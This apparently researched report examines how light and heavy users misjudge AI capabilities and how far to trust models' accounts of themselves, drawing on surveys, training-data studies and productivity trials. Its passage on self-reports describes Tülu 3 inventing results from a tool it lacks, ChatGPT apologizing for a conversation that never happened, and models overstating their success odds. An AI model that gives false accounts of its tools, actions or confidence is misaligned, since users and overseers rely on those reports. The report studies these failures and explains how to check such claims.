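# Why people who rarely use AI underrate its capabilities yet accept a model's own claims about what it can do

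## Two judgements: what a system can do, and whether to believe it about itself

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it one fragment at a time. Companies also offer the same models as agents, which carry out longer tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. People learn what these systems can do by using them, hearing about them and, unusually for a machine, asking them.

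Commentators often say that people who rarely use AI underrate its abilities but believe what a chatbot says it can do. A person could make both errors because they involve separate judgements, even though someone who thinks little of a machine has little reason to trust its account of itself. A person draws on experience to estimate how often a chatbot would get a tax question right, and can do so without asking the chatbot anything about itself. Deciding whether to believe the chatbot when it says "Yes, I can do your taxes" is a judgement about testimony.

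Capability means what a system can do on a task when someone sets it up properly and asks it well, which may differ from what one user saw. Light users use chatbots or agents rarely or never, and heavy users use them daily, though the cutoffs vary by survey. Neither term describes a person's AI literacy, which researchers measure by testing knowledge of how AI works, and a heavy user can score low on that test.

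It is hard to judge what an AI system can do from a chat window. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) argues that capability belongs to the whole product, meaning the model's fixed weights (the numbers set by training) plus the instructions, search tools, memory and filters that a company adds. In one of Lin's examples, researchers connected an older model, Codex, to public genetics databases. The combination scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Results also depend on how people work with the model. In a 2024 trial that Lin cites, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnosis than doctors with conventional resources. A later trial used the same cases, but the doctor and the model assessed each one independently before the model combined their assessments. Doctors' accuracy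 then reached 82–85%, against 75% with conventional resources. A light user who has typed a few questions into a free chatbot has tried only one set-up, and only a few times.

### Where a chatbot's account of itself comes from

A model's training shapes what it says about itself. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens of books, web pages and code. All of that text is older than the finished model, so it can include science fiction, news about earlier chatbots and complaints about their mistakes, but no record of how the new model performs.

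Pretraining text also contains very little of the language chatbots use to talk about themselves. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted stock phrases in several bodies of training text. "As an AI language model" never appears in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection assembled before chatbot transcripts were common. In Dolma, a newer collection that contains such transcripts, the phrase appears 0.28 times per billion tokens. It appears about 2,664 times per billion in the curated example dialogues that developers use in the next stage, post-training. In that stage, they train the model to answer as an assistant and then adjust it towards the answers that human raters prefer.

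In Šekrst's counts, the phrase "I don't have access" occurs about 100 times per billion tokens in Dolma, 729 times in the example dialogues and 1,489 times in the data on raters' preferences. The people who prepare such data cannot know which tools a later product will attach, so a model might under-claim by denying access inside a product that provides it. First-person talk about being an AI also depends heavily on format. In one assistant model, about 34% of sampled texts contained it, but the share fell to about 5% when Šekrst removed the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak. These models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial chatbots, so the exact rates will not carry over.

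A small amount of post-training data can be enough to give a model an identity. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined Tülu 3, a model that the Allen Institute for AI built and released with all of its training data. Only 220 of about 940,000 training examples concern who the model is. Tülu 3 overgeneralizes from them and sometimes says that the Allen Institute also made other companies' models. The training data also led to a false claim about tools. In one set of mathematics examples, 65% of the answers use a Python module for algebra. Tülu 3 has no access to Python, yet it sometimes writes out a call to the module and invents the result. Researchers also give models identities on purpose. For *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), they prepared 1,200 dialogues for each self-conception they wanted a model to adopt, each consisting of one question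 about identity and an answer.

Models seem to acquire a picture of AI assistants in general this way. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models to forecast their own behaviour, and found that forecasts about "capable AI agents in general" fitted each model at least as well as its forecasts about itself. They suggest that models learn this picture from text about AI assistants. Their results fit that explanation, but unlike Šekrst, they did not trace the picture to particular texts. Asking in the second person mainly changed the level of the answers, with models predicting less misbehaviour and higher scores on ability tests for themselves than for a generic agent. Blandfort and Pawar added that comparison after seeing the results, so it is more a description than a planned test.

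Facts that postdate training have to come from the system prompt, text that the developer places before a conversation. The 24 July 2026 prompt in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the model its name and a list of sister products. It also describes how Anthropic suspended access to two other models on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, and notes that this notice is Claude's only source for these events. *Microsoft and OpenAI, stop telling chatbots to roleplay as AI*, a forum post from the early days of Bing's chatbot, argued that chatbots describe themselves as AI because their developers tell them to play that part. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. The same model can therefore have this information about itself in Anthropic's own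 app but lack it in another company's.

A model may not have a full list of its own tools. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, noticed a new instruction for the model to search for tools before saying it can't access a person's calendar, files, location or past conversations. The product holds some tools back until the model searches for them, so a denial without a search could be false. Five months later Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a conversation-ending tool that the published prompt no longer mentioned. The model gave detailed rules for the tool and attributed them to blocks of instructions that vary with the features enabled in a session. Willison's evidence for those unpublished blocks is the model's own report, which is plausible because Anthropic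 states that it publishes only one version of the core prompt for each current model and that other chats use other versions.

### Five kinds of self-report

A self-report is anything a model says about itself. An over-claim is a self-report of an ability the model lacks or an action it didn't take, and an under-claim is a denial of an ability it has or an action it took. Most self-reports that matter to ordinary users fall into five types, each of which needs a different check.

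| Subject | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | "I can translate this contract" | Run the task several times in the same set-up and score the results |
| Tools | "I can't open web pages" | Compare the claim with the product's list of enabled tools, or request an action that leaves a trace |
| Past actions | "I have saved the file" | Look for the file, the log entry or the earlier conversation |
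| Confidence | "I'm 90% sure" | Collect many such statements and count how often the answers were right |
| Identity | "I am model X, made by company Y" | Consult the provider's record of which model handled the request |

Claims about consciousness are missing from the table because nobody knows how to check them. Šekrst, who studied those claims, proposes a standard for testimony that is also useful for the claims that are in the table. A report is evidence for its content only if it is about the speaker and the state it describes helped to produce it. A tape of someone saying that it is raining carries no information about today's weather. A model's statement that it can edit your spreadsheet may be just as uninformative, but the user can check it by opening the spreadsheet after the model has tried.

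Checking an ability takes more than one attempt, because a model's output varies from run to run. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely its solution to a small programming exercise was to call any of a list of common built-in functions. The model put the chance at 0.92. In five separate attempts at the exercise, one solution called a listed function, a rate of 0.20. Five attempts give only a rough rate, and Zeng and colleagues chose the case to illustrate failure, but almost any claim about behaviour can be tested by getting the forecast in one conversation, running the task in others and comparing the results. The conversations should be similar, because whether self-reports predict behaviour depends on whether researchers elicit both in the same context, according to a short survey of earlier work in *Don't Ask* (2026).

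A model's claims about its tools are only sometimes reliable. A model that has been given tool descriptions can copy them out, and Willison got a list of 23 named tools from Claude by asking for one. This is closer to reading than to introspection, and it fails when the product leaves a tool out of the text.

When asked about its past actions, a model often has no record to consult. The AI Weirdness post *chatgpt will apologize for anything* describes asking ChatGPT to revisit its advice from "last month" to hire a giraffe as chief executive of a startup. ChatGPT apologized because the question invited an apology, although no such conversation had taken place. The post is aimed at journalists and users who ask a chatbot why it did something and treat the reply as an explanation.

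Users have practical reasons to ask a model what it is. One prompt in *STEMMA* (2026), which tests whether models name themselves consistently, comes from someone who uses several chatbots, has put a work subscription on a personal account and needs to know whose website to visit. A model's name is harder for it to get right than it looks, because the name is a fact about a product. According to the prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share one underlying model and differ in their safety measures, so a model could hardly tell from its weights which of the two it was. Even the name in the app's menu can mislead, because Anthropic explains in the July prompt that its safeguards send some queries addressed to Fable 5 to Opus 5 instead.

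### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

Stated confidence can be good in one respect and useless in another, so it helps to have separate terms. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of success. When a well-calibrated model gives answers 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right. Overconfidence is the average predicted success rate minus the actual rate, in percentage points. Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures, whatever its average level.

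Suppose that two models each attempt ten tasks, and that each completes six of them.

| | Confidence on the 6 successes | Confidence on the 4 failures | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Model B | 95% | 75% | 87% | 27 points |

Model A is perfectly calibrated and has no discrimination at all. Its figure is correct on average and gives a user no help in deciding which of the ten results to check. Model B is badly overconfident, yet it discriminates perfectly, since every task at 75% failed. A user with a long record of Model B's answers could learn to read "75%" as a warning. A newcomer would read it as good odds. (Zero overconfidence does not guarantee calibration, because forecasts that are too high and too low can cancel out.)

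Researchers therefore score the two properties separately. Blandfort and Pawar report a correlation, which shows whether forecasts rise and fall with the behaviour, and a signed bias, which shows whether they are too high or too low overall. If a small change to a question alters a model's answer in only 5% of cases, the model can score 95% on "Would this change alter your answer?" by always replying no. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a rule that always gives the most common answer, and count only the remainder as skill. A heavily overconfident model can still show some discrimination, though perhaps mostly at the low end of the scale. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, from Carnegie Mellon University, advises users to ask chatbots how sure they are, because an admission of low confidence is a good sign that the answer shouldn't be trusted.

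### How thin experience can produce both errors

A simple calculation shows how one person could both underrate a system and rely on what it says about itself. Suppose a user estimates the chance of success as the share of past attempts that worked, and counts the model's claim "I can do this" as 10 more successes. After *s* successes in *n* tries, the estimate is *s*/*n* before the claim and (*s* + 10)/(*n* + 10) after it. If the model answers "I cannot", the user adds 10 failures, and the estimate becomes *s*/(*n* + 10).

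| User's experience | Before asking | After "I can do this" | After "I cannot do this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light user, 1 success in 4 tries | 25% | 79% | 7% |
| Heavy user, 80 successes in 100 tries | 80% | 82% | 73% |
| Heavy user on a harder task, 30 successes in 100 tries | 30% | 36% | 27% |

Both users treat the claim in the same way, but the light user's estimate changes much more because the claim makes up 10 of their 14 observations (about 71%), compared with 10 of the heavy user's 110 (about 9%). If the true success rate is 80%, the light user starts 55 points too low and the claim happens to correct the error. If the true rate is 30%, the light user starts close to it and ends 49 points too high. A false "I cannot" lowers the light user's estimate to 7%, and a person with an estimate that low may never make a fifth attempt.

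The starting figure of 25% may have a cause other than bad luck. If the four tries were a fair sample from a system that succeeds 80% of the time, the chance of one success or none would be less than 3%. A gap that wide would more likely come from different tasks, a weaker version of the product or a tool that was switched off, and more tries of the same kind, however many, would not close it.

This is arithmetic, not a finding about people. The figure of 10 is arbitrary, and the result depends on how far each person trusts the claim. A sceptical light user who counts it as a single success moves only from 25% to 40%. A trusting heavy user who counts it as 100 successes moves from 30% to 65% on the harder task, and is then the more mistaken of the two if the true rate is 30%. The correct weight also varies, and it should be zero for a model that answers "I can" to every request, because that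 answer gives no information about any of them.

Even frequent users may give too much weight to what a model says about itself. In One Useful Thing's *How to Get an AI to Lie to You*, an experienced user explains that asking a chatbot why it chose its words cannot reveal the reason, but admits to still asking ChatGPT why it made particular decisions.

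## Surveys of light and heavy users, and who is nearer the truth

In the calculation above, the light user starts with far too low an estimate of what AI can do. To find out whether real light users do too, a pollster would ask people what AI can do today, sort the answers by how often each person uses it, and compare them with AI's measured performance. Pollsters have asked a lot about use but less about ability, and they have seldom sorted answers about ability by how often people use AI. The large surveys of 2025 and 2026 include no measure of performance.

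Surveys also differ in whom they count as a light user. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of US adults in May 2026 had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Both polls came from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, but the earlier one (2025) asked whether people *ever* use such models, and nearly half of those who did used them less than several times a week. Weekly use therefore probably rose more steeply than the two figures suggest. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey of 38,375 adults in the summer of 2026, found that 55% of workers use AI for their job less than once a month or never. The same person can easily be a weekly user in one survey and a non-user in another. None of these cut-offs measures AI literacy, which psychologists have related to people's willingness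 to use AI.

### Ratings of what AI can do today

Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online for the first wave of its Anthropic Public Record, which YouGov ran in November and December 2025. Respondents rated how well an AI tool could do each of 14 workplace tasks today, using a five-point scale. Anthropic counted the top three points as "as good or better" than a human. Research had the highest share of these ratings, at 75% of respondents, and service and support had the lowest, at 44%. Anthropic kept people who skipped a question or answered "don't know" in the total, so the other 56% did not all rate AI worse than a human at service and support.

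These ratings are fairly high, but they come from the whole sample. Anthropic published a breakdown by frequency of AI use for people's fears but not for the 14 ratings, so the largest survey on the subject does not show whether light users gave lower ratings. An online panel also misses people without internet access, who are presumably among the lightest users.

The Public Record does show that avoiding AI is poor evidence of a low opinion of it. People were more willing to accept AI on tasks they thought it did well, yet even on research and data analysis, where they rated it highest, nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work. An older survey supports this. Pew Research Center (2025) questioned 5,273 employed Americans in October 2024, when 16% did at least some of their work with AI. Another 25% hardly used it but said it could do at least some of their work. "At least some"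 is a low bar, but this group outnumbered those who were already using AI for some of their work.

### Being afraid of AI and thinking it weak

The fears that Anthropic broke down by AI use are evidence against the common claim. Among people who use AI at work every day, 54% worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who don't use AI at all. The figures were 46% and 62% for the fear that people will become unable to think for themselves. Education does not explain the difference, since people with postgraduate degrees worried more about job losses than people with a high-school education or less, and the heaviest users were more likely than average to have been to college.

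Someone who thought AI was useless would have little reason to expect it to take jobs, unless they expected employers to replace people with a system that does the work badly. Anthropic suggests that using AI could calm people either because they learn to use it to support their work, which makes replacement look less likely, or because they discover its limitations. The second explanation would mean that non-users have been overrating AI.

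Gallup's *AI: Major Threat or Just the Next Tech Thing?* shows a wider gap, which is easy to misread. Gallup asked US adults to choose whether AI is just the latest of many advances that people will learn to use, or is very different from earlier technology and threatens to harm humans and society. They split evenly, at 49% each. But 71% of daily users of generative AI chose "just the latest advance", compared with 35% of people who never use it.

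People who never use generative AI are more likely to see it as a new kind of threat. Neither of Gallup's statements is about what AI can do, though, and a person who expects a technology to harm society probably thinks it can do quite a lot. Gallup's question also combines novelty with danger, so it has no answer for someone who considers AI entirely new and mostly good, as plenty of heavy users do. People's general mood about AI doesn't show how capable they think it is either. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9% were more excited than concerned, but people in either group could hold any opinion of how well the systems work.

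### Anthropic's staff and everybody else

For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees, who are among the heaviest users of AI anywhere. In one part of the survey, conducted in August 2026, respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can already do, according to Park's (2026) Korean summary of the full report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*. They disagreed about how much time AI saves and what to expect from it over the next few years.

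| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (people who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 (people with jobs) | 5% | Over half |
| Average share of own working time that AI could handle by 2030 (people with jobs) | 28% | 75% |

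The best evidence against the claim that the public underrates AI is that ordinary Americans and the people who build AI gave similar answers about what it can do now. If ordinary Americans thought the systems much weaker than they are, their answers should have been well below the builders', unless the builders underrate the systems too.

The comparison supports only a tentative conclusion. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers excluded them from that question's results. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. People who have barely used a chatbot are the most likely to say they don't know, so the published average may include few of them. By some definitions, the average adult was also no longer a light user in August 2026. And two averages can match even when some people rate AI far too high and others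 far too low.

Sacher and colleagues asked only people who use AI at work about time saved, so those figures compare one set of users with another. The staff could be right about their own jobs. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August AI agents were working six hours at the company for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. An accountant who occasionally pastes a letter into a free chatbot has a different experience, and both the accountant and the staff could be reporting theirs accurately.

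Sacher and colleagues chose the staff because they build and use the most advanced AI every day. They know things that outsiders don't, and may have used models that the company has not released. But their employer, which ran the poll, depends for its success on AI becoming more capable, and people who expect little of AI are less likely to apply for a job there. Sacher and colleagues fairly stress that the staff's answers are not company plans or forecasts, but the staff still have a stake in the answers. Nobody can yet check the answers about 2030. The public's view is also changing. When the pollsters asked 7,613 adults the same questions in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%.

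### The same question about one's own job

A gap in views of AI's present ability does appear when people judge their own work. For its Economic Index Survey, launched in April 2026, Anthropic asked Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could already do entirely on its own. It then linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to records of how they used Claude, excluding anyone with fewer than five sessions between mid-May and early June. About 33% of these users put the share between 30% and 60%, another 14% between 60% and 90%, and around 4% said AI could do practically everything. In total, about half put the share at 30% or more, so the title of The Decoder's article on the survey, *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, overstates the result.

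Employed Americans in the expectations survey thought AI would be able to handle an average of 28% of their working time in 2030. So roughly half of these regular Claude users think AI already does as much of their work as the average worker expects it to do in four years. The comparison is rough because one question was about tasks and the other was about working time.

The two groups also do different jobs. About 30% of the Claude users worked in computing or mathematics, against 4% of the US workforce. Programming is among the tasks AI does best, so a programmer's high figure and a nurse's low one could both be correct. Estimates also differed by experience. Claude users with at least 15 years of work experience put the share of tasks that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work. When Anthropic asked what AI would never be able to do, the more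 experienced users tended to mention judgement, context and dealing with people. They may know better what their work requires, or senior jobs may be harder to automate.

### Karpathy's explanation

Andrej Karpathy, a member of OpenAI's founding team who later directed AI at Tesla, argued in April 2026 that people disagree about AI because they have used different things. He was responding to a remark that how awed people are by AI depends entirely on how much they use it to code. Karpathy thought there was a growing gap in understanding, with two causes.

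One is the age and price of what people have tried. Many people, he suggested, used the free version of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and let it shape their views too much. They laugh at invented facts and at viral clips in which a chatbot fumbles an easy question, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash. Karpathy didn't deny that these failures happen. His point was that old or free models reveal little about the newest paid agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which write and run software. (Viewers may also read too much into any single failure, whichever model produced it.)

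The other cause, Karpathy argued, is that the most dramatic recent gains came in programming, mathematics and research. Paying more would not close the gap, because even someone who spends $200 a month on the best models may see little change if they use them for searching, writing or advice. He gave two reasons for the uneven gains. The first is that developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can by running a program's tests, and judging an essay is much harder. The second is that business customers pay well for technical work, so the companies assign more people to it.

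Karpathy therefore saw two groups talking past each other. People in the first have used a weak product or asked an ordinary question. People in the second pay for the strongest agents and use them professionally in technical fields, where they watch a model finish in an hour work they would have expected to take days or weeks. He joked that the second group suffers from "AI Psychosis", but he thought its members had good reason to take the pace of progress seriously. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, drew a large following early in 2026. Karpathy passed on a suggestion that this may have been because many non-technical people, who had known AI only as the ChatGPT website, were using an agent for the first time.

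Willison (2026) noted that people assume ChatGPT's voice mode runs on OpenAI's best model, because speaking to an AI feels more advanced than typing to it. In April 2026 it ran on a much older and weaker model. When asked for its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, the voice mode gave April 2024. That answer is a self-report, but it fits Willison's description of a model from the era of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Someone who talked to the voice mode every day could therefore count as a heavy user in a survey without knowing what OpenAI's best model can do.

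Anthropic's usage records offer some support for Karpathy. About 54% of Claude Code sessions ran on Opus, then Anthropic's more capable line of models, compared with 10% of conversations in its chat and office products. So people who code with Claude use the stronger models more often than people who chat with it. In the Economic Index Survey, users who did a larger share of their sessions in Claude Code also thought AI could do more of their work.

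The August survey of the public fits Karpathy's explanation less well. If old and free models had set most people's expectations, US adults should have rated AI's present abilities clearly lower than Anthropic's staff did, and on average they didn't. Karpathy was describing posts he saw on X, where people who mock AI and people who build with it are both far more vocal than the average American, so his explanation may apply to those two minorities rather than to the public.

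### Heavy users misjudge AI too

A trial of experienced programmers is the best-known evidence that people who use AI can overrate it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran the trial in early 2025, and Becker, Rush and colleagues described it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The 16 programmers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and they supplied 246 real tasks from those projects. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, along with the Claude models of the day.

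Before they started, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts also wrongly predicted a saving, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Nearly all of these programmers had used language models before, but fewer than half had used Cursor, the tool in question. They misjudged how much the AI helped them, which is a narrower matter than what it can do. A model might write good code and still slow down an expert who has to explain a familiar project to it and then check the result.

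METR measured the slowdown in early 2025. It started another round that August with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. For programmers who had taken part in the original trial, AI now seemed to shorten tasks by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For new recruits the estimate was 4% shorter, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because the experiment had begun to miss the tasks where AI helped most. Some programmers would no longer take part if it meant working without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then.

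The difference between felt and measured speed is still a reason for caution about other evidence, because most figures on time saved are people's own estimates. For example, 59% of Anthropic staff say that AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less, and in an earlier survey Anthropic's employees estimated that Claude had raised their productivity by 50%. Lazer and colleagues found that 9% of US workers save at least eight hours a week and account for more than half of all the hours saved. None of these figures comes from timing people with and without AI.

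Wilmers and colleagues have firmer evidence because they counted output. As agents spread through Anthropic, the company produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. Individual employees' output also rose after they took up new tools. The additional code was not necessarily better, and other changes at a fast-growing company could have helped. Even so, the counts give some reason to think the staff's enthusiasm has a basis in fact, unlike the METR programmers'.

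### A yardstick for both groups

Judging whether light or heavy users are nearer the truth requires a measure of AI performance that doesn't come from users, and the Remote Labor Index is one of the better ones. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the briefs from paid freelance projects that professionals had already completed, then counted how often human judges considered the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

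Someone who formed an accurate view of AI in October 2025 and hasn't looked since would now be about 39 points too low by this measure. Light users can therefore underrate AI without being prejudiced against it, because they go longer between uses almost by definition. The 39-point gap quantifies Karpathy's argument about old models. The error also depends on which model is being judged. A belief that AI can complete a fifth of such projects is about right for Opus 5.5 but too low by half for Fable 5.2.

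The same scores suggest that the public somewhat overrated AI in late 2025. Three-quarters of Americans told Anthropic that AI was at least as good as people at research, while the best agents were failing at more than nine in ten freelance projects. These findings don't directly contradict each other, because respondents may have taken "research" to mean looking something up, which is far easier than delivering a finished architectural plan. Still, they are a reason not to assume that the public's errors all run in one direction. An opinion that was accurate in 2025 could also be an underestimate a year later if the person hasn't changed it.

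The index covers only whole projects done remotely for clients, so it doesn't measure how well AI answers tax questions or drafts difficult emails, which is what many light users want from a chatbot. A pollster could still use it to settle a good part of the dispute by showing people the briefs for a sample of projects, asking how likely a named agent is to do each one acceptably, and comparing the forecasts with the results.

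Such a study should score people's discrimination, meaning how well they can tell which tasks a model will complete, as well as their average error, as researchers do for models' confidence. A light user who says "40%" for every project would be almost exactly right on average about an agent that completes 41.3% of them, but would have no idea which ones to hand over. A heavy user could be far too optimistic overall and still give better advice about which projects to give the agent.

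### Does using AI change people's minds about it?

Even if heavy users do rate AI higher, using it may not be the reason. Anthropic raises this problem in its discussion of the Economic Index Survey, where people who hand whole tasks to Claude think AI can do more of their work. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether they came to think so by watching Claude finish the tasks or handed them over because they already believed it could do them.

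Several details suggest that heavy users were partly inclined to believe in AI before they used it. In the Public Record, about 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and at home. Nearly two-thirds of these users said they try new technology early, compared with 30% of the public. Anthropic attributed their lower worry to the outlook of early adopters, not to anything they had learned from AI.

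Gallup also found that people who own smart devices, such as robotic vacuum cleaners and fitness trackers, were around 20 percentage points more likely than people who don't to think that AI will do good. People learn almost nothing about language models from owning a robotic vacuum cleaner, so that gap more likely reflects the kind of people who buy gadgets. The same kind of people probably account for some of the 36-point gap between daily users of generative AI and people who never use it.

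Gallup itself leans towards the other reading and suggests that acceptance may follow as use expands. The trend so far gives that little support. Many more Americans used AI in June 2026 than a year earlier, yet the share who told Pew that they were more concerned than excited went from 50% to 52%. A shift of that size could be chance, and bad news about AI might have cancelled out the effect of good experiences. But a strong calming effect of use ought to have left some trace. (These are all measures of attitude, and beliefs about ability could have moved differently.)

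Sacher and colleagues think experience best explains why the public and Anthropic's staff differ. They point out that in both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment. The groups seem to reason alike about the labour market but to have seen AI do different things. This explanation is plausible for the figures on time saved but weaker for the forecasts, because the pattern would look the same if people who already expected rapid progress had gone to work for an AI company.

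METR's original trial is also relevant because AI use was assigned at random. The programmers had months of practice on work they knew intimately, yet their average estimate of the time saved only went from 24% to 20%, a 4-point change when an accurate estimate required 43. One likely reason is that nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so users never see the comparison. Capability may be easier to learn about than speed, since a crash is easy to notice.

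An experiment on beliefs about capability could lend current agents to randomly chosen non-users, and ask both them and a comparison group to rate AI before and after the loan. This would avoid the trouble METR had in its later round, because the experiment would not take AI away from people who rely on it.

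## Seven studies of AI literacy and willingness to use AI

Surveys that group people by how often they use AI don't measure how much they know about it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) tested people's knowledge of AI and found that low scorers were generally more willing to use it. Low scorers also rated AI as less capable in one study and less ethical in another. This is close to the common claim about people who rarely use AI, because those who thought less of AI were more willing to give it a task.

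Most people expect those who know more about AI to want to use it more. When Tully and colleagues asked 432 people in four groups (users of X, users of LinkedIn, business students and an online panel), between 64% and 74% of each group predicted this, and at most 19% predicted the reverse. All 36 senior executives they questioned at a European insurance company would have aimed new AI products at customers who know more about AI. Language models made the same wrong prediction, Longoni said in an interview (The Capitol Forum, *Transcript of Conference Call*, 2025). The researchers had written their knowledge test for a different paper and compared its scores with willingness to use AI only as a routine check. When they found a negative correlation, they assumed they had made a mistake and ran the study again.

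### How the researchers measured knowledge

Tully and colleagues used two multiple-choice tests. For the first test, they drafted 47 questions and cut them to 25 with advice from data scientists, programmers and ChatGPT. Its questions cover topics such as what training data is for, where people's files in "the cloud" are stored (in a large server farm) and whether an algorithm produces web search results. Some are only loosely about AI, such as one on a US health privacy law. For the second test, Claude and ChatGPT each wrote a question for every item on a published list of 17 AI competencies, and the researchers chose the better of each pair. In one question, test-takers pick which of four things does not run on AI (a basic calculator).

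These tests have right answers, so they measure what people know, not what they think they know. Longoni stressed this difference in the interview, saying that people often mistake the finding for the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which unskilled people overrate their own skill. The studies can't show that effect, since nobody asked participants how much they thought they knew.

The tests have two weaknesses for this report. Neither test has a question about how a language model produces text or what a chatbot could know about itself, so a person could get full marks and still believe a chatbot that says it has saved a file. A few questions are also partly matters of opinion. On a question about what AI typically excels at, "pattern recognition" is marked right and "creativity" wrong, so someone who is impressed by AI-written songs may lose a point. Such questions can't explain the whole result,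 though, because scores on the technical questions alone also predicted receptivity.

### The results

The correlations in this table are derived from the paper's test statistics. A negative correlation means that people (or countries) with less knowledge were more receptive to AI.

| Study | Participants | Knowledge measure | Receptivity measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | National index of AI talent | Agreement with four favourable statements about AI | −0.60 |
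| 2 | 234 undergraduates | 25 questions | Willingness to use a chatbot for four writing assignments | −0.23 |
| 3 | 401 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs | 17 questions | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults, representative of the population | 25 questions | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks | −0.32 |
| 5 | 1,000 members of an online panel | 17 questions | The four statements from Study 1 | −0.07 |
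| 6 | 1,099 Mechanical Turk workers | 25 questions | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks | −0.19 |
| 7 | 1,006 members of a consumer panel | 17 questions | Preference for AI over a human on ten tasks | Negative or positive, depending on the tasks |

Study 1 has the largest correlation but provides the least evidence about individuals. It measures literacy with an index of each country's AI talent, built from job titles, programming activity and coursework. It measures receptivity with a 2021 Ipsos poll that asked 19,504 adults whether they agreed with four statements, such as that AI makes their lives easier. Agreement was about 6 percentage points lower in a country with twice the talent score of another, or about 4 points lower after Tully and colleagues adjusted for human development (income, schooling and life expectancy). But a country can have many AI engineers while its other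 residents know little about AI. The poll was also taken a year before ChatGPT was released, and one of its statements, that AI will profoundly change the respondent's daily life, is a prediction that someone who dislikes AI could easily agree with.

Students in Study 2 read a one-page report that ChatGPT had written about a war. They then rated how they would use such a tool on a scale from 1 (not using it) to 5 (handing in its text unchanged). The assignments included a report on the outbreak of the First World War and a poem about falling in love in Venice. Ratings were 0.05 points lower for each extra correct answer on the test, so two students seven answers apart would differ by about a third of a point. Low scorers were also more likely to say they would use the tool at all, so the difference was not just that more knowledgeable students would use it more cautiously.

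In Study 3, the researchers asked participants about their past use of AI and measured other factors that might explain the link with literacy. People who knew more about AI were more willing to adopt new technology in general, so enthusiasm for technology does not explain why low scorers used AI more. AI literacy correlated with general knowledge of history, biology, geography and literature (r = 0.51), but lower AI literacy still predicted greater use after the researchers adjusted for general knowledge, attitude to technology, desire for autonomy and gender.

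Studies 4, 6 and 7 used a seven-point scale from "definitely prefer the human" to "definitely prefer the AI algorithm". A higher score does not necessarily mean enthusiasm for AI, since a person who moves from 2 to 3 still prefers the human. In Study 4, each extra correct answer was associated with a drop of 0.10 points on this scale. The link was by far the weakest in Study 5, where knowledge explained about 0.5% of the variation in receptivity.

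### Magic and awe

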